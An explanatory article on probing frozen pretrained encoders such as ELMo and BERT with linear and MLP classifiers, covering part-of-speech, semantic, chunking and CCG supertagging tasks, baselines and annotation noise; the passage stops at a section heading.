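# Probing Pretrained Language Encoders for Linguistic Knowledge

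## Encoders and probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a linguistic label, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal vectors of a pretrained language model. The language model learned from raw text without such labels, and it stays unchanged while the probe trains on large collections of text that linguists have labelled by hand. When the probe labels new text well, people commonly conclude that the model has learned the property in question. Probes are also called auxiliary classifiers or diagnostic classifiers.

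Much of this literature studies encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn each word of a sentence into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers or more) that depends on the context available to the network. Each layer of an encoder computes a new vector for every word from the vectors of the layer below. A word's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer.

### One word in two sentences

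Before encoders, the standard practice was to give each word in the vocabulary a single fixed vector. GloVe, a popular collection of these static vectors, is built from statistics on which words occur near each other. It has one vector for "play", whether the word refers to a move in baseball or a theatre performance. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, found that the words with the closest GloVe vectors to "play" include "playing", "game", "players" and "football". The nearest words are a mix of verbs and nouns, and most relate to sport.

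They then took the vectors that their own encoder, ELMo, produced for "play" in "Chico Ruiz made a spectacular play on Alusik's grounder" and "Olivia De Havilland signed to do a Broadway play for Garson". In a corpus that labels each word with its dictionary sense, the closest match to the baseball "play" came from a sentence praising a ballplayer, and the closest match to the Broadway "play" came from one about actors with good roles in a successful production.

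Peters and colleagues also tested whether ELMo's vectors separate word senses, since two chosen sentences are weak evidence. They averaged the vectors for each sense of a word and assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 69.0 F1 (a measure of accuracy out of 100), compared with 65.9 for always picking the sense that the WordNet dictionary lists first. The contextual vectors do separate senses, but their advantage over this simple rule is smaller than the "play" example might suggest.

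Static vectors also limit the accuracy of any classifier that relies on them. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, gave the example of "put", whose tense depends on the sentence. Because its vector never changes, a classifier must always predict the same tense, and can do no better than the most frequent one. Köhn used the policy of predicting each word's most frequent label, computed from training data, as an approximate upper bound. A classifier that uses contextual vectors can exceed this bound. Later work therefore keeps GloVe as a baseline, since the gap between a probe on GloVe and a probe on an encoder roughly measures what context adds.

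### ELMo, the OpenAI transformer and BERT

ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) contains two recurrent networks of a type called LSTM, which work through a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary along. One goes left to right and learns to predict the next word. The other goes right to left and learns to predict the previous one. For a sentence of words $t_1, \dots, t_N$, training maximises

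$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[\log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}) + \log p(t_k \mid t_{k+1}, \dots, t_N)\big].$$

Each network has two recurrent layers. Below them, layer 0 builds a vector from the word's spelling, without context. At each recurrent layer, Peters and colleagues join the two networks' vectors for a word end to end, so the result covers the context on both sides of the word. But the networks run separately, so no unit in the recurrent layers can combine a clue on the left with one on the right.

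OpenAI's first transformer language model, also from 2018, has twelve layers. In a transformer, each layer uses a mechanism called attention to compute a word's new vector directly from its own vector and those of other words. The OpenAI model learns to predict the next word, so each word's vector can depend only on that word and the words to its left. Its vector for "play" in the baseball sentence can reflect "Ruiz" and "spectacular" but not "grounder," which comes later.

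BERT is a transformer that uses the context on both sides of a word at every layer. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explain in *BERT* that ordinary next-word prediction can't train such a model, because with several two-way layers, information about a word would leak back to it through its neighbours and make predicting it trivial. Instead, they pick 15% of positions at random for the network to predict, replacing the word with a special mask symbol at 80% of these positions, replacing it with a random word at 10%, and leaving it unchanged at 10%. They include the last two cases because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model. BERT also learns to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text.

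The direction of training matters a good deal for tasks about individual words. Devlin and colleagues trained one copy of BERT to predict masked words and another to predict words from left to right, using the same data and leaving out next-sentence prediction. They then fine-tuned both on SQuAD, a test in which the system marks the part of a paragraph that answers a question. The left-to-right copy scored 77.8 F1 and the masked-word copy 87.9.

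*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) probed all three systems, including two variants of ELMo with different network architectures.

| Encoder | Layers above layer 0 | Context behind a word's vector | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo (original) | 2, recurrent | both sides, computed separately | 800 million tokens of news, sentences shuffled |
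| ELMo (4-layer) | 4, recurrent | both sides, computed separately | same news text |
| ELMo (transformer) | 6, transformer | both sides, computed separately | same news text |
| OpenAI transformer | 12, transformer | left side only | 800 million tokens from over 7,000 unpublished books |
| BERT (base) | 12, transformer | both sides at every layer | about 3,300 million tokens: the books and English Wikipedia |
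| BERT (large) | 24, transformer | both sides at every layer | same as BERT (base) |

These encoders differ in several ways, and Liu and colleagues did not try to control for all of them. If BERT beats the OpenAI transformer on some task, the cause could be that BERT uses context from both sides of a word, that it was trained on four times as much text, or that the OpenAI model was trained on lowercased text. Only the three ELMo models allow a fair comparison of architectures.

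### Running the experiment

To probe an encoder for part of speech, the experimenter first freezes it, so that later steps don't change its weights. Fine-tuning, the alternative, updates the whole network on the labelled data. It often scores better, but a good result may then reflect what the encoder learned from the labels. Frozen encoders can score almost as well. On named-entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations), Devlin and colleagues got 96.4 F1 by fine-tuning BERT (base) and 96.1 by feeding frozen vectors from its top four layers into a small recurrent network.

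Next, the experimenter runs each labelled sentence through the frozen encoder and stores one vector per word at each layer. BERT and the OpenAI transformer split many words into pieces and produce a vector for each piece. "Grounder" might become "ground" and "er", but the tag applies to the whole word. Liu and colleagues keep the vector of the last piece, while Devlin and colleagues kept the first in their named-entity experiment. The last piece is the safer choice for a left-to-right encoder because only its vector can reflect the whole word. ELMo avoids the problem by building one vector per word from its characters.

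The experimenter then trains the probe by pairing each stored vector with its tag and adjusting the probe to raise the probability of the correct tags. Liu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, making at most 50 passes through the data and stopping early once the results no longer improved. Finally, the probe labels sentences it was not trained on, and the experimenter counts how many words it labels correctly.

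A probe's score means little by itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a score of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low. Researchers commonly set a floor by always guessing the most frequent label, or by probing static vectors or an encoder with random weights. For an upper limit, they use human performance or the best task-specific system that isn't restricted to frozen vectors.

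### Linear probes, MLP probes and the scalar mix

Let $h$ be the representation of one word, a vector of $d$ numbers, and let there be $K$ possible labels. A linear probe computes

$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $A$ is a matrix with one row per label and $b$ holds one constant per label. Each row of $A$ gives its label a score, a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. The softmax turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities by $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The probe's answer is the label with the highest score.

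Köhn pointed out that a linear classifier assigns each label a single convex region of the space, with flat boundaries. Suppose the vectors $x$ and $y$ both get label $c$, and let $z = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda y$, with $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, be any point between them. Because the scores are linear, each label's score at $z$ is the same mixture of its scores at $x$ and $y$. Label $c$ has the highest score at both $x$ and $y$, so it also has the highest score at $z$. High accuracy for a linear probe therefore means that the encoder has placed most words with the same tag inside one such region.

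An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts at least one hidden layer in between:

$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(A_2 \max(0, A_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

The elementwise maximum sets negative values to zero, which lets the MLP probe learn rules that no linear probe can. For example, an MLP probe could learn a label that applies exactly when two numbers in $h$ have the same sign, but a linear probe could not. The MLP probe also has many more parameters. For BERT (base), with $d = 768$ and 50 labels, a linear probe has 38,450 parameters, while an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units, the size Liu and colleagues used, has 838,706.

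Either kind of probe can work from a single layer or from all of them through a scalar mix, which Peters and colleagues introduced with ELMo. For word $k$, with representations $h_{k,0}, \dots, h_{k,L}$ at the encoder's layers, the mix is

$$m_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j h_{k,j}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(w).$$

The weights $s_j$ are positive and sum to 1, and $\gamma$ rescales the result. The probe learns $w$ and $\gamma$ along with its own parameters, while the encoder stays frozen. The weights are the same for every word, so the mix can favour a layer for a whole task but not for a particular word.

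Liu and colleagues give their tagging probes only the vector of the word in question, even for finding the boundaries of phrases, where a word's neighbours would obviously help. With a single vector as input, any information about the rest of the sentence must have come through the encoder, whereas a probe with access to the whole sentence could work out the context for itself. The recurrent network that Devlin and colleagues put on top of frozen BERT had that access, so their score of 96.1 shows that frozen vectors are useful for finding names, but not how much of the context the encoder had already captured. Liu and colleagues also chose a linear probe, to concentrate on information that is easy to extract from the vectors.

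### Early uses

Köhn's study, among the first of this kind, applied linear classifiers to static vectors in seven languages and tried to recover each word's part of speech, case, gender, number and tense. Researchers soon began probing the internal layers of networks. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) asked in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* whether a translation system learns the syntax of the source language as a by-product of its training. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks. They compared their probes to thermometers because the probes take readings at many places without changing the network.

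In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) probed vectors that represent whole sentences. They trained MLP probes on data from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences to recover a sentence's length, the words in it and their order. They assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode it, or at least not in a useful way. Much of the later literature relies on the converse, that if a classifier can predict a property, the vector encodes it, which is harder to defend.

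### Four claims behind one number

Belinkov's formal definition shows how much goes into a probing result. An original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, after training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$. For BERT, $x$ is a passage with hidden words and $\hat{y}$ is the network's guess at them. The representation at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. A probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a predicted property $\hat{z}$, after training on a labelled dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$. The outcome is a single number,

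$$\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P),$$

which depends on the probe, the model and both datasets. A sentence such as "BERT knows parts of speech" credits all of it to $f$.

In a modest version of the usual inference, Liu and colleagues write that if a simple model can predict a linguistic fact about a word from its vector alone, it is reasonable to conclude that the vector encodes the fact. The stronger conclusion, that the encoder "knows and uses" the fact, combines four claims that need different evidence.

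The weakest claim a probing study can make is that a probe can predict the label from the encoder's representations. Comparing the probe's accuracy on held-out text with a sensible baseline shows whether this is true for the dataset used.

A probe may succeed because of what it learned in training rather than what the representation encodes. Adi and colleagues found an early example when they averaged word vectors into sentence vectors, which discards word order, and trained a probe to predict which of two given words came first in the sentence. The probe was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they gave it only the vectors of the two words, accuracy fell by about three points, so the probe had mostly learned which words tend to come early in English sentences. Control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones, test for a related problem in word-level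 probing.

Information about a property can also be present in a form that only a powerful probe trained on a lot of data could recover. In the image networks that Alain and Bengio probed, no layer can hold more information about the picture's category than it receives from the layer below. Yet in ResNet-50, one of these networks, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed. The deeper layers had put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

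The strongest claim is that the model uses the property to produce its output. Even high probe accuracy cannot establish this, because the experimenter trains $f$ once, collects its vectors, and then evaluates only $g$, without using the model's output $\hat{y}$. Testing whether a part-of-speech distinction affects the words BERT predicts requires an intervention, in which the experimenter alters the representation and checks whether the predictions change.

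## The four labelling tasks

A probe's findings depend on the labels it learns to predict. Studies of single-word vectors mostly use four tasks: part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking and supertagging with Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG). In each task, every token (a word or punctuation mark) gets one label from a fixed list. The lists range from 17 labels to more than a thousand.

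| Task | Corpus | Text | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Penn Treebank | Wall Street Journal | about 50 | accuracy |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Universal Dependencies English Web Treebank | web text | 17 | accuracy |
| Semantic tagging | Groningen Meaning Bank | English texts | 66 | accuracy |
| Chunking | CoNLL 2000 | Wall Street Journal | up to 23 | F1 over whole chunks |
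| CCG supertagging | CCGbank | Wall Street Journal | 1,286 in the training sections | accuracy |

Accuracy is the percentage of tokens labelled correctly. *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2017) illustrates semantic tagging with the sentence "Sarah bought herself a book". Its labels in all the schemes are as follows.

| Word | Penn tag | Universal tag | Semantic tag | Chunk label | Supertag |
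|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | NNP | PROPN | PER (person) | B-NP | $NP$ |
| bought | VBD | VERB | EPS (past event) | B-VP | $((S\backslash NP)/NP)/NP$ |
| herself | PRP | PRON | REF (reflexive) | B-NP | $NP$ |
| a | DT | DET | DIS (existential) | B-NP | $NP/N$ |
| book | NN | NOUN | CON (concept) | I-NP | $N$ |

These supertags are slightly simplified. For example, CCGbank also marks the sentence as declarative, and it labels a bare name $N$ and then converts it to $NP$ with a rule.

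### Parts of speech

The Penn Treebank contains about 50,000 sentences (a million words) from the Wall Street Journal, with a part-of-speech tag for each word and a phrase-structure tree for each sentence. Its tags combine word class with inflection. "Bought" is VBD (past tense) in the example but VBN (past participle) in "Sarah had bought a book". "Book" is NN (singular noun) in the example but VB (base form of a verb) in "Sarah wants to book a flight". In each case, a word or two of context is enough to choose the tag.

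The Universal Dependencies project annotates many languages with the same scheme. Its 17 part-of-speech tags ignore most inflection, so "bought" is VERB both as a past tense and as a past participle. But they separate the auxiliary "had" (AUX) in "had bought" from the main verb "had" (VERB) in "had a book", while the Penn Treebank uses VBD for both. The English Web Treebank applies this scheme to text such as reviews, emails and blogs. Liu and colleagues probe for parts of speech on both treebanks.

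### Semantic tags

*Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks* (Bjerva, Plank and Bos, 2016) introduced semantic tagging to help programs turn sentences into formal representations of their meaning. Part-of-speech tags leave out distinctions that these representations require. For example, the Penn Treebank tags "every", "no" and "some" all as DT (determiner), although swapping one for another can change a sentence's meaning. Semantic tagging labels them AND (universal), NOT (negation) and DIS (existential), respectively.

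The scheme also gives proper nouns different tags for people, organisations, places and other entities, so semantic tagging includes much of named-entity recognition. It divides common nouns into concepts, like "wheel", and roles, like "boxer". As Belinkov and colleagues explain, the same individual can have several roles but can't be two different concepts.

The tag for some tokens depends on the sentence. A comma can introduce an apposition ("Elsevier, the Dutch publisher") or separate the items of a list. The word "a" is usually existential, but *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (Abzianidze and Bos, 2017) tags it AND in "$100 a day", which means the same as "$100 each day".

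Belinkov and colleagues compare "Sarah bought herself a book" with "Sarah herself bought a book". The Penn tag of "herself" is PRP (personal pronoun) in both. The semantic tag is REF in the first sentence, where "herself" stands for the person who gets the book, and EMP in the second, where it adds emphasis. The difference matters for translation because Spanish uses "se" for the reflexive and "misma" for the emphatic.

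In this pair, a tagger could get both labels right by looking only at the previous word, which is a verb in one sentence and a name in the other. This shortcut fails on "the book that Sarah wrote herself", where "herself" follows a verb but is emphatic. A high score on semantic tags might come partly from such simple cues, depending on how many test sentences they cover.

Bjerva and colleagues list 75 tags in 13 coarse groups, such as names, events and logical words, and 66 of them occur in their data. Their training text, from the Groningen Meaning Bank, has 42,599 sentences and about 930,000 tokens. A token can be a multi-word expression, such as an organisation's name. Both Liu and colleagues and Belinkov and colleagues use this dataset. Abzianidze and Bos later revised the scheme for a successor project, the Parallel Meaning Bank, removing 15 tags and adding 13 for a total of 73, so results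 on the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Chunks

A chunk is a main word and any words before it that belong to the same phrase. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz, 2000) defined the standard version of the chunking task for a competition. "The current account deficit" is one noun chunk, and "may not want to sell" is one verb chunk. Chunks never overlap, and a phrase after the main word becomes a separate chunk. A preposition therefore usually forms a chunk by itself, and the noun phrase after it forms another.

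There are 11 types of chunk, but noun, verb and preposition chunks make up 91% of those in the training data. A word's label is B-X if it begins a chunk of type X, I-X if it continues one, and O if it is outside every chunk. Having separate labels for beginning and continuing distinguishes adjacent chunks of the same type. In the Sarah sentence, the noun chunks "herself" and "a book" would look like a single phrase if all three words had the label "inside a noun chunk". To label "book" correctly, a probe needs evidence that the phrase started at the previous word.

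Researchers score chunking on whole chunks. Precision $P$ is the percentage of predicted chunks that are correct, recall $R$ is the percentage of true chunks that the system finds, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a probe labels "book" as B-NP and gets every other word right. Its token accuracy is 80%. But it has split "a book" into two chunks, so it predicts five chunks, and only three of them match the four true chunks. Precision is 60%, recall is 75%, and F1 is 66.7. Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz advise against using token accuracy for this task because it is only loosely related to precision and recall.

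Scoring whole chunks is demanding for Liu and colleagues' probes, which label each word from its own vector without using the label predicted for the previous word. They can produce impossible sequences, such as I-NP directly after B-VP. Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz suggest treating the stray label in such a sequence as the start of a new chunk.

The training data comes from four sections of the Penn Treebank, with 211,727 tokens, and the test data from a fifth.

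### Supertags and almost parsing

CCG is a theory of grammar that puts nearly all the information about how words combine into the words themselves. Each word has a category, which serves as its supertag. The basic categories include $S$ (sentence), $NP$ (noun phrase), $N$ (noun) and $PP$ (prepositional phrase). The others are built from these with slashes. A word with category $X/Y$ combines with a $Y$ on its right to give an $X$, and a word with category $X\backslash Y$ combines with a $Y$ on its left to give an $X$:

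$$X/Y \quad Y \;\Rightarrow\; X \qquad\qquad Y \quad X\backslash Y \;\Rightarrow\; X$$

"Slept" has the category $S\backslash NP$, because it forms a sentence with a subject on its left. In "Sarah read a book", "read" also has an object on its right, so its category is $(S\backslash NP)/NP$. In "Sarah bought herself a book", "bought" has two objects, so its category is $((S\backslash NP)/NP)/NP$.

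The supertags in the table are enough to work out the structure of the whole sentence. The method is the one that Hockenmaier and Steedman (2007), in *CCGbank*, use for "I give them money":

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{bought + herself:} \quad & ((S\backslash NP)/NP)/NP \quad NP \;\Rightarrow\; (S\backslash NP)/NP \\
\text{a + book:} \quad & NP/N \quad N \;\Rightarrow\; NP \\
\text{bought herself + a book:} \quad & (S\backslash NP)/NP \quad NP \;\Rightarrow\; S\backslash NP \\
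\text{Sarah + bought herself a book:} \quad & NP \quad S\backslash NP \;\Rightarrow\; S
\end{aligned}
$$

These five supertags and two rules allow only one structure. "A" can only combine with "book", and "bought" must combine with "herself" before "a book". CCG has further rules for relative clauses and coordination, but the categories still determine what can combine with what. Choosing the right supertags is therefore most of the work of parsing. Part-of-speech tags constrain the structure much less. For instance, the sequence NNP VBD PRP DT NN does not show that "bought" has two objects.

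Bangalore and Joshi (1999) called this "almost parsing" in *Supertagging*. They worked with tree-adjoining grammar, a different theory in which each word's label is a small piece of a syntax tree, but the idea carries over to CCG.

In *The Importance of Supertagging for Wide-Coverage CCG Parsing*, Clark and Curran (2004) measured how much supertagging speeds up parsing. Their parser took 3,523 seconds to parse 2,401 sentences when it started with about three candidate supertags per word. Starting with about 1.4 candidates per word cut this to 608 seconds, and further restrictions on the search cut it to 67. With the correct supertag given for every word, the parser took 18 seconds.

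The "almost" is still necessary because supertags leave out some facts about a sentence. "Promise" and "persuade" have the same category in "Sarah promised Tom to leave" and "Sarah persuaded Tom to leave", but Sarah leaves in the first and Tom in the second.

Prepositions show how much a supertag can depend on the rest of the sentence. Clark, in the lecture slides *CCG Supertagging*, contrasts "He goes on the road with his piano" with "A bitter conflict with global implications". The Penn tag of "with" is IN (preposition) in both. Its supertags are

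$$((S\backslash NP)\backslash(S\backslash NP))/NP \quad\text{and}\quad (NP\backslash NP)/NP.$$

In both sentences, "with" combines with a noun phrase on its right. The resulting phrase modifies a verb phrase on its left in the piano sentence and a noun phrase on its left in the conflict sentence.

The sentences "Sarah bought a book with her savings" and "Sarah bought a book with a torn cover" are identical up to and including "with". The word "with" also has the same part-of-speech tag, chunk label and semantic tag in both. Only its supertag differs, and the evidence for that comes later in the sentence. A left-to-right encoder such as the OpenAI transformer would produce the same vector for "with" in both sentences, so no probe on that vector could get both supertags right. An encoder that sees both sides has access to the necessary words, but it must also represent that people pay with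 savings and that books have covers.

The supertags also distinguish the two uses of "herself". In "Sarah herself bought a book", the pronoun modifies the noun phrase before it, so its category is $NP\backslash NP$, and "bought" takes one fewer object than in "Sarah bought herself a book".

CCGbank is the Penn Treebank converted into CCG. Hockenmaier and Steedman's program converted 99.44% of the sentences. The standard training sections have 929,552 tokens and 1,286 different categories. The word "with" appears with 47 of these categories and "is" with 109, but 439 categories occur only once. According to NLP-progress, a website that collects results on language-processing tasks, supertaggers have traditionally learned only the 425 categories that occur at least ten times, although they are scored on all the categories in the test set. Clark and Curran found that a cut-off of this kind left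 out only 0.2% of the training tokens. A probe can therefore score very well without ever predicting most of the labels, so its overall accuracy shows little about rare constructions.

Per-word accuracy also makes the task look easier than it is. Clark notes that a conventional tagger with about 92% accuracy makes two or three mistakes per sentence, which is too many for reliable parsing.

### The most-frequent-tag baseline

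The most-frequent-tag baseline is a simple way to measure how much a task depends on context, because it uses none. It gives each word the tag that word had most often in the training data, which is also the rule behind Köhn's upper bound for static vectors. Words not seen in training get the most common tag overall. "Herself" has a different semantic tag in each of the two Sarah sentences, so the baseline can get only one of them right.

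| Labels | Most-frequent-tag accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | 91.95 | Belinkov and colleagues |
| Parts of speech, English Universal Dependencies | 85.06 | Bjerva and colleagues |
| Semantic tags, Groningen Meaning Bank | 82.00 | Belinkov and colleagues |
| Semantic tags, Groningen Meaning Bank | 84.64 | Bjerva and colleagues |
| CCG supertags | about 72 | Clark |

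The two results for semantic tags differ even though the data is nearly the same. The papers report slightly different token counts, so how the text was prepared may be part of the reason.

On the Penn Treebank, the baseline mislabels the part of speech of only 8% of tokens, so a probe can score above 90% using hardly any context. The baseline's error rate is 15 to 18% for semantic tags and about 28% for supertags, which leaves much more room for context to improve accuracy.

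Equal scores can therefore mean different things on different tasks. Based on the figures from Belinkov and colleagues, a probe that scored 96 on both parts of speech and semantic tags would remove half of the baseline's errors on parts of speech, but nearly four-fifths of them on semantic tags. They also trained a network directly on each task as a rough upper limit for their probes, and it reached 95.55 on parts of speech and 91.41 on semantic tags. This limit is less than four points above the baseline for parts of speech and more than nine points above it for semantic tags.

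The baseline makes some errors because it ignores context and others because it has never seen the word. Unseen words probably explain why it does worse on Universal Dependencies than on the Penn Treebank, even though Universal Dependencies has fewer tags. The Universal Dependencies training set has about 205,000 tokens, compared with 908,000 for the Penn Treebank, so more of the test words are likely to be new. An encoder can often guess the tag of a new word from its spelling, so beating the baseline on such words is not evidence that it uses context.

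New words are a small part of the problem for supertags. Hockenmaier and Steedman found that 3.8% of the tokens in the development section were words absent from the training sections. If Clark's test text was similar, more than 20 of the 28 points must come from known words whose supertag varies.

The choice of baseline can change a study's conclusion. Belinkov and colleagues point out that earlier work, including Shi and colleagues', compared probes with a rule that gives every word the same tag, which is much weaker than the most-frequent-tag baseline. Their own probes of translation systems only roughly matched that baseline on parts of speech, though they clearly beat it on semantic tags.

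For chunking, Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz used a different baseline, which picks the most frequent chunk label for each part of speech. It scored 77.07 F1, while the best system in the competition scored 93.48. A word's part of speech is a poor guide to where a chunk begins. "Book" is a singular noun in both "Sarah likes book fairs" and "a book", but it starts a chunk in the first and continues one in the second.

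### Errors and machine-made labels

A probe learns from the labels in a corpus, including the wrong ones. Hockenmaier and Steedman cite an estimate that 3% of the part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank are wrong, and their conversion program changed at least one tag in 7% of sentences. If the test labels have a similar error rate, a difference of a few tenths of a point between two encoders that both score around 97 is hard to interpret, because the better one may only be matching the annotators' habits more closely.

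Chunk labels and supertags come from the same treebank, so its mistakes can affect them too. Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz describe verb phrases whose main verb is tagged as a common noun, an error they had to accept. Converting the treebank into these labels also adds errors. Ramshaw and Marcus (1995) derived noun chunks from the treebank in a similar way in *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning*. They acknowledged "a small percentage of errors" but saw no other practical way of getting enough data.

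The supertags of prepositions are particularly uncertain. The supertag of "with" depends on whether its phrase completes the verb's meaning or merely adds information, and the treebank does not mark this reliably. Hockenmaier and Steedman rely on a tag for "closely related" phrases, and treat every prepositional phrase without that tag as an optional addition. The tag is missing in "replaced with a different kind of filter", where the phrase arguably completes the verb's meaning, and present in "redeploy their money at lower rates", where it arguably only adds information. A probe that labels these cases sensibly will be marked wrong.

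The problem is larger for semantic tags because a program produced most of them. Researchers call such labels "silver" and those that people have checked "gold". Bjerva and colleagues ran a simple rule-based tagger over the Groningen Meaning Bank and corrected its output by hand only for some phenomena. A probe that scores well on silver tags has learned to reproduce the tagger's rules, which is different from learning the distinctions the tags are supposed to capture. The rules take parts of speech and named-entity labels as input, so semantic tagging also overlaps with part-of-speech tagging. A vector that represents parts of speech well can therefore be enough to predict many semantic tags.

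Bjerva and colleagues also had a gold test set of 356 sentences and 1,718 tokens. A neural tagger they trained on silver labels scored 95.14 on silver test data and 83.64 on gold. Mistakes in the silver labels may be one cause of the drop. But the most-frequent-tag baseline also fell, from 84.64 to 77.39, so the gold sentences may differ more from the training text. The gold set is too small to show which explanation is right, and its labels are not fully independent of the rules, because one of the researchers made them by correcting the rule-based tagger's output.

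The Parallel Meaning Bank has more gold data. Abzianidze and Bos had 2,400 checked English sentences with 14,600 tokens, on which the baseline scored 82.18. *Evaluating Scoped Meaning Representations* (2018) reports that the project's first public release contained gold meaning representations for over 3,000 sentences, most of them fairly short. Liu and colleagues used the older silver labels, which are far more plentiful, so their semantic-tagging scores measure agreement with a program's labels.

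### Grammatical theory and choice of text

Linguists disagree about how to describe sentences, and each label set reflects one side's choices. Supertags depend on theory the most. Clark and Curran note that tree-adjoining grammars extracted automatically from the Penn Treebank have between 2,000 and 9,000 word labels, depending on the settings, which is far more than CCGbank has. *Revisiting Supertagging for Faster HPSG Parsing* (Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2023) uses supertags from another theory, head-driven phrase structure grammar.

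An encoder might represent syntax well but organise it in a way that fits another grammatical theory better than CCG. In that case, a low score on CCG supertags would partly measure the mismatch. A high score is easier to interpret, since many of the facts behind a supertag, such as how many objects a verb has, matter in any theory.

Semantic tagging is also tied to CCG. In the Parallel Meaning Bank, a program combines each word's semantic tag with its CCG category to produce the word's formal meaning. The tags are designed to complement syntax, and they leave out much of the information already in the CCG category. Scores on semantic tags and supertags therefore measure two parts of the same approach to meaning.

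Some of CCGbank's choices are practical compromises. It does not represent number agreement between subject and verb. It also does not distinguish a list of noun phrases from an apposition like "Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group", because the treebank marks both the same way. A probe's success on supertags is therefore not evidence that an encoder represents agreement or apposition. Semantic tagging does distinguish lists from appositions, through the tag of the comma.

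The labelled text is narrow too. The Penn Treebank, the chunking data and CCGbank all contain the same Wall Street Journal articles, so good results on all three are weaker evidence of general ability than good results on three separate corpora would be. Hockenmaier and Steedman mention that questions are rare in the newspaper, so probes are trained and tested on few of them. The newspaper text may also favour ELMo, which learned from news, over BERT, which learned from books and Wikipedia. The English Web Treebank provides a check on other text, but only for parts of speech. Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez found that their comparisons changed with the test set, even among sets from the same domain as the training data.

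All of these corpora are in English. *The Parallel Meaning Bank* (Abzianidze, Bjerva and colleagues, 2017) extends semantic tags to German, Italian and Dutch, using a collection of over 11 million words in those languages and English. A program labels the English sentences, people correct some of its output, and the labels are then copied to the matching words of the translations, on the assumption that translation preserves meaning. New languages can be added only with texts translated from English (Abzianidze, van Noord and colleagues, 2020). The labels are therefore likely to miss distinctions of meaning that English lacks, and a probe trained on them could not show whether an encoder represents those distinctions.

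## What linear probes recover

When researchers write that an encoder "encodes" a property, they usually mean that a simple probe can predict the property from the encoder's frozen vectors. Liu and colleagues ran the main early test of how widely such claims hold, training linear probes on six encoders for seventeen English tasks. These include the four labelling tasks and others that require information about larger structures or pairs of words.

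In some of the additional tasks, the probe again labels a single word. One task is to classify what a preposition expresses, such as a place in "at this hotel" or a time in "in Oct 2007". Another, event factuality, is to rate from −3 to 3 whether an event happened. For example, "Jo didn't remember to leave" means that Jo stayed, whereas "Jo didn't remember leaving" suggests that Jo left.

Other tasks concern a pair of words, such as whether one grammatically depends on the other or whether they refer to the same entity. The probe receives the two vectors and their elementwise product, $[w_1, w_2, w_1 \odot w_2]$. Without the product, a linear probe could only add up separate evidence from each word, so it could not learn to detect whether two words match.

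### Scores on the labelling tasks

The table compares linear probes on GloVe and on the best layer of BERT (large) with the best earlier system built for each task. The last column gives the share of the gap between GloVe's score and 100 that BERT closes.

| Task | GloVe | BERT (large) | Earlier system | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCG supertags | 71.58 | 94.28 | 94.7 | 80% |
| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | 90.49 | 96.73 | 97.96 | 66% |
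| Parts of speech, Web Treebank | 83.93 | 95.80 | 95.82 | 74% |
| Chunking (F1) | 62.28 | 93.64 | 95.77 | 83% |
| Semantic tags | 80.92 | 93.83 | 95.15 | 68% |

On supertagging, the GloVe probe mislabels 28.42% of tokens and the BERT probe mislabels 5.72%, which is 80% fewer errors. On Penn Treebank part-of-speech tagging, the error rate falls from 9.51% with GloVe to 3.27% with BERT, a 66% reduction.

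The difference arises because context can resolve most of the GloVe probe's errors on supertags. This follows from the probe's scores, which are slightly below the most-frequent-tag baseline on every task where that baseline is known, as Köhn's upper bound would suggest.

Context can fix fewer of the errors in part-of-speech tagging. An estimated 3% of the Penn Treebank's tags are wrong, and BERT's error rate is already close to that. If no system could predict the wrong tags, BERT would have removed about 96% of the removable errors. That figure is too high, because the earlier tagger's error rate is only 2.04%, which suggests that it predicts some of the wrong tags. But the calculation shows how much the 66% depends on a few percentage points of annotation noise.

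Access to spelling and the subject matter of the pretraining text may also affect probe accuracy. The best single-layer score for part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank is 97.31, from the 4-layer ELMo, which builds its word vectors from characters and was pretrained on news. BERT (large) scores highest on the Web Treebank, but by only 0.2 points.

Vector size alone cannot explain the gains. BERT (large) has 1,024 numbers per word and this version of GloVe has 300, so a linear probe has more parameters with BERT. But layer 0 of BERT (large), whose vectors are full size and contain no information from other words, scores only 71.06 on supertags.

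### Comparisons with earlier systems

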